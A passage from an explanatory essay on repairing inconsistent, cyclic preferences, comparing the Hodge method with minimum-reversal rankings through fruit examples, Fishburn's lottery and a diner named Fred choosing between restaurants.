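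In the essay on inconsistent preferences, niplav compares the Hodge method with finding a ranking that changes as few preferences as possible. Reversing one preference is enough to break a cycle among three fruits. But if we don't know how strong the preferences are, all three reversals are equally good, and the person has to choose one arbitrarily. With many options, finding the ranking with the fewest changes can also take far too long to compute, while the Hodge method stays manageable.

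However, niplav found that the Hodge method can reverse preferences even within a group of options that the person already ranked consistently. Changing as few preferences as possible can do this too, but in niplav's tests on small sets of options, it preserved these consistent rankings more often on average.

The result also conflicts with Fishburn's lottery. The strengths in that example were 1 for apple over banana, 2 for banana over orange and 3 for orange over apple. The cyclic part is again 2, and removing it leaves the banana and the orange tied, one unit above the apple. In the unbeaten lottery, however, the orange is the least likely fruit, and the apple is twice as likely as the orange. We would therefore give different advice from the same three numbers depending on whether we treat the cycle as an error or as part of what the person wants.

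If the cycle comes from slips and random variation, we lose little by discarding it, but we lose more in Fred's case. The repaired numbers put the saltimbocca slightly above the spaghetti and the spaghetti slightly above the pizza, so Fred should go to the trattoria. To get this result, the method in effect treats every $2 he spends as lowering an option's value by about 0.27, and $4 as lowering it by twice that. The repaired ranking no longer contains his original judgements that $2 hardly mattered and that $4 did, though he might accept this as a sensible correction, since the money does add up.
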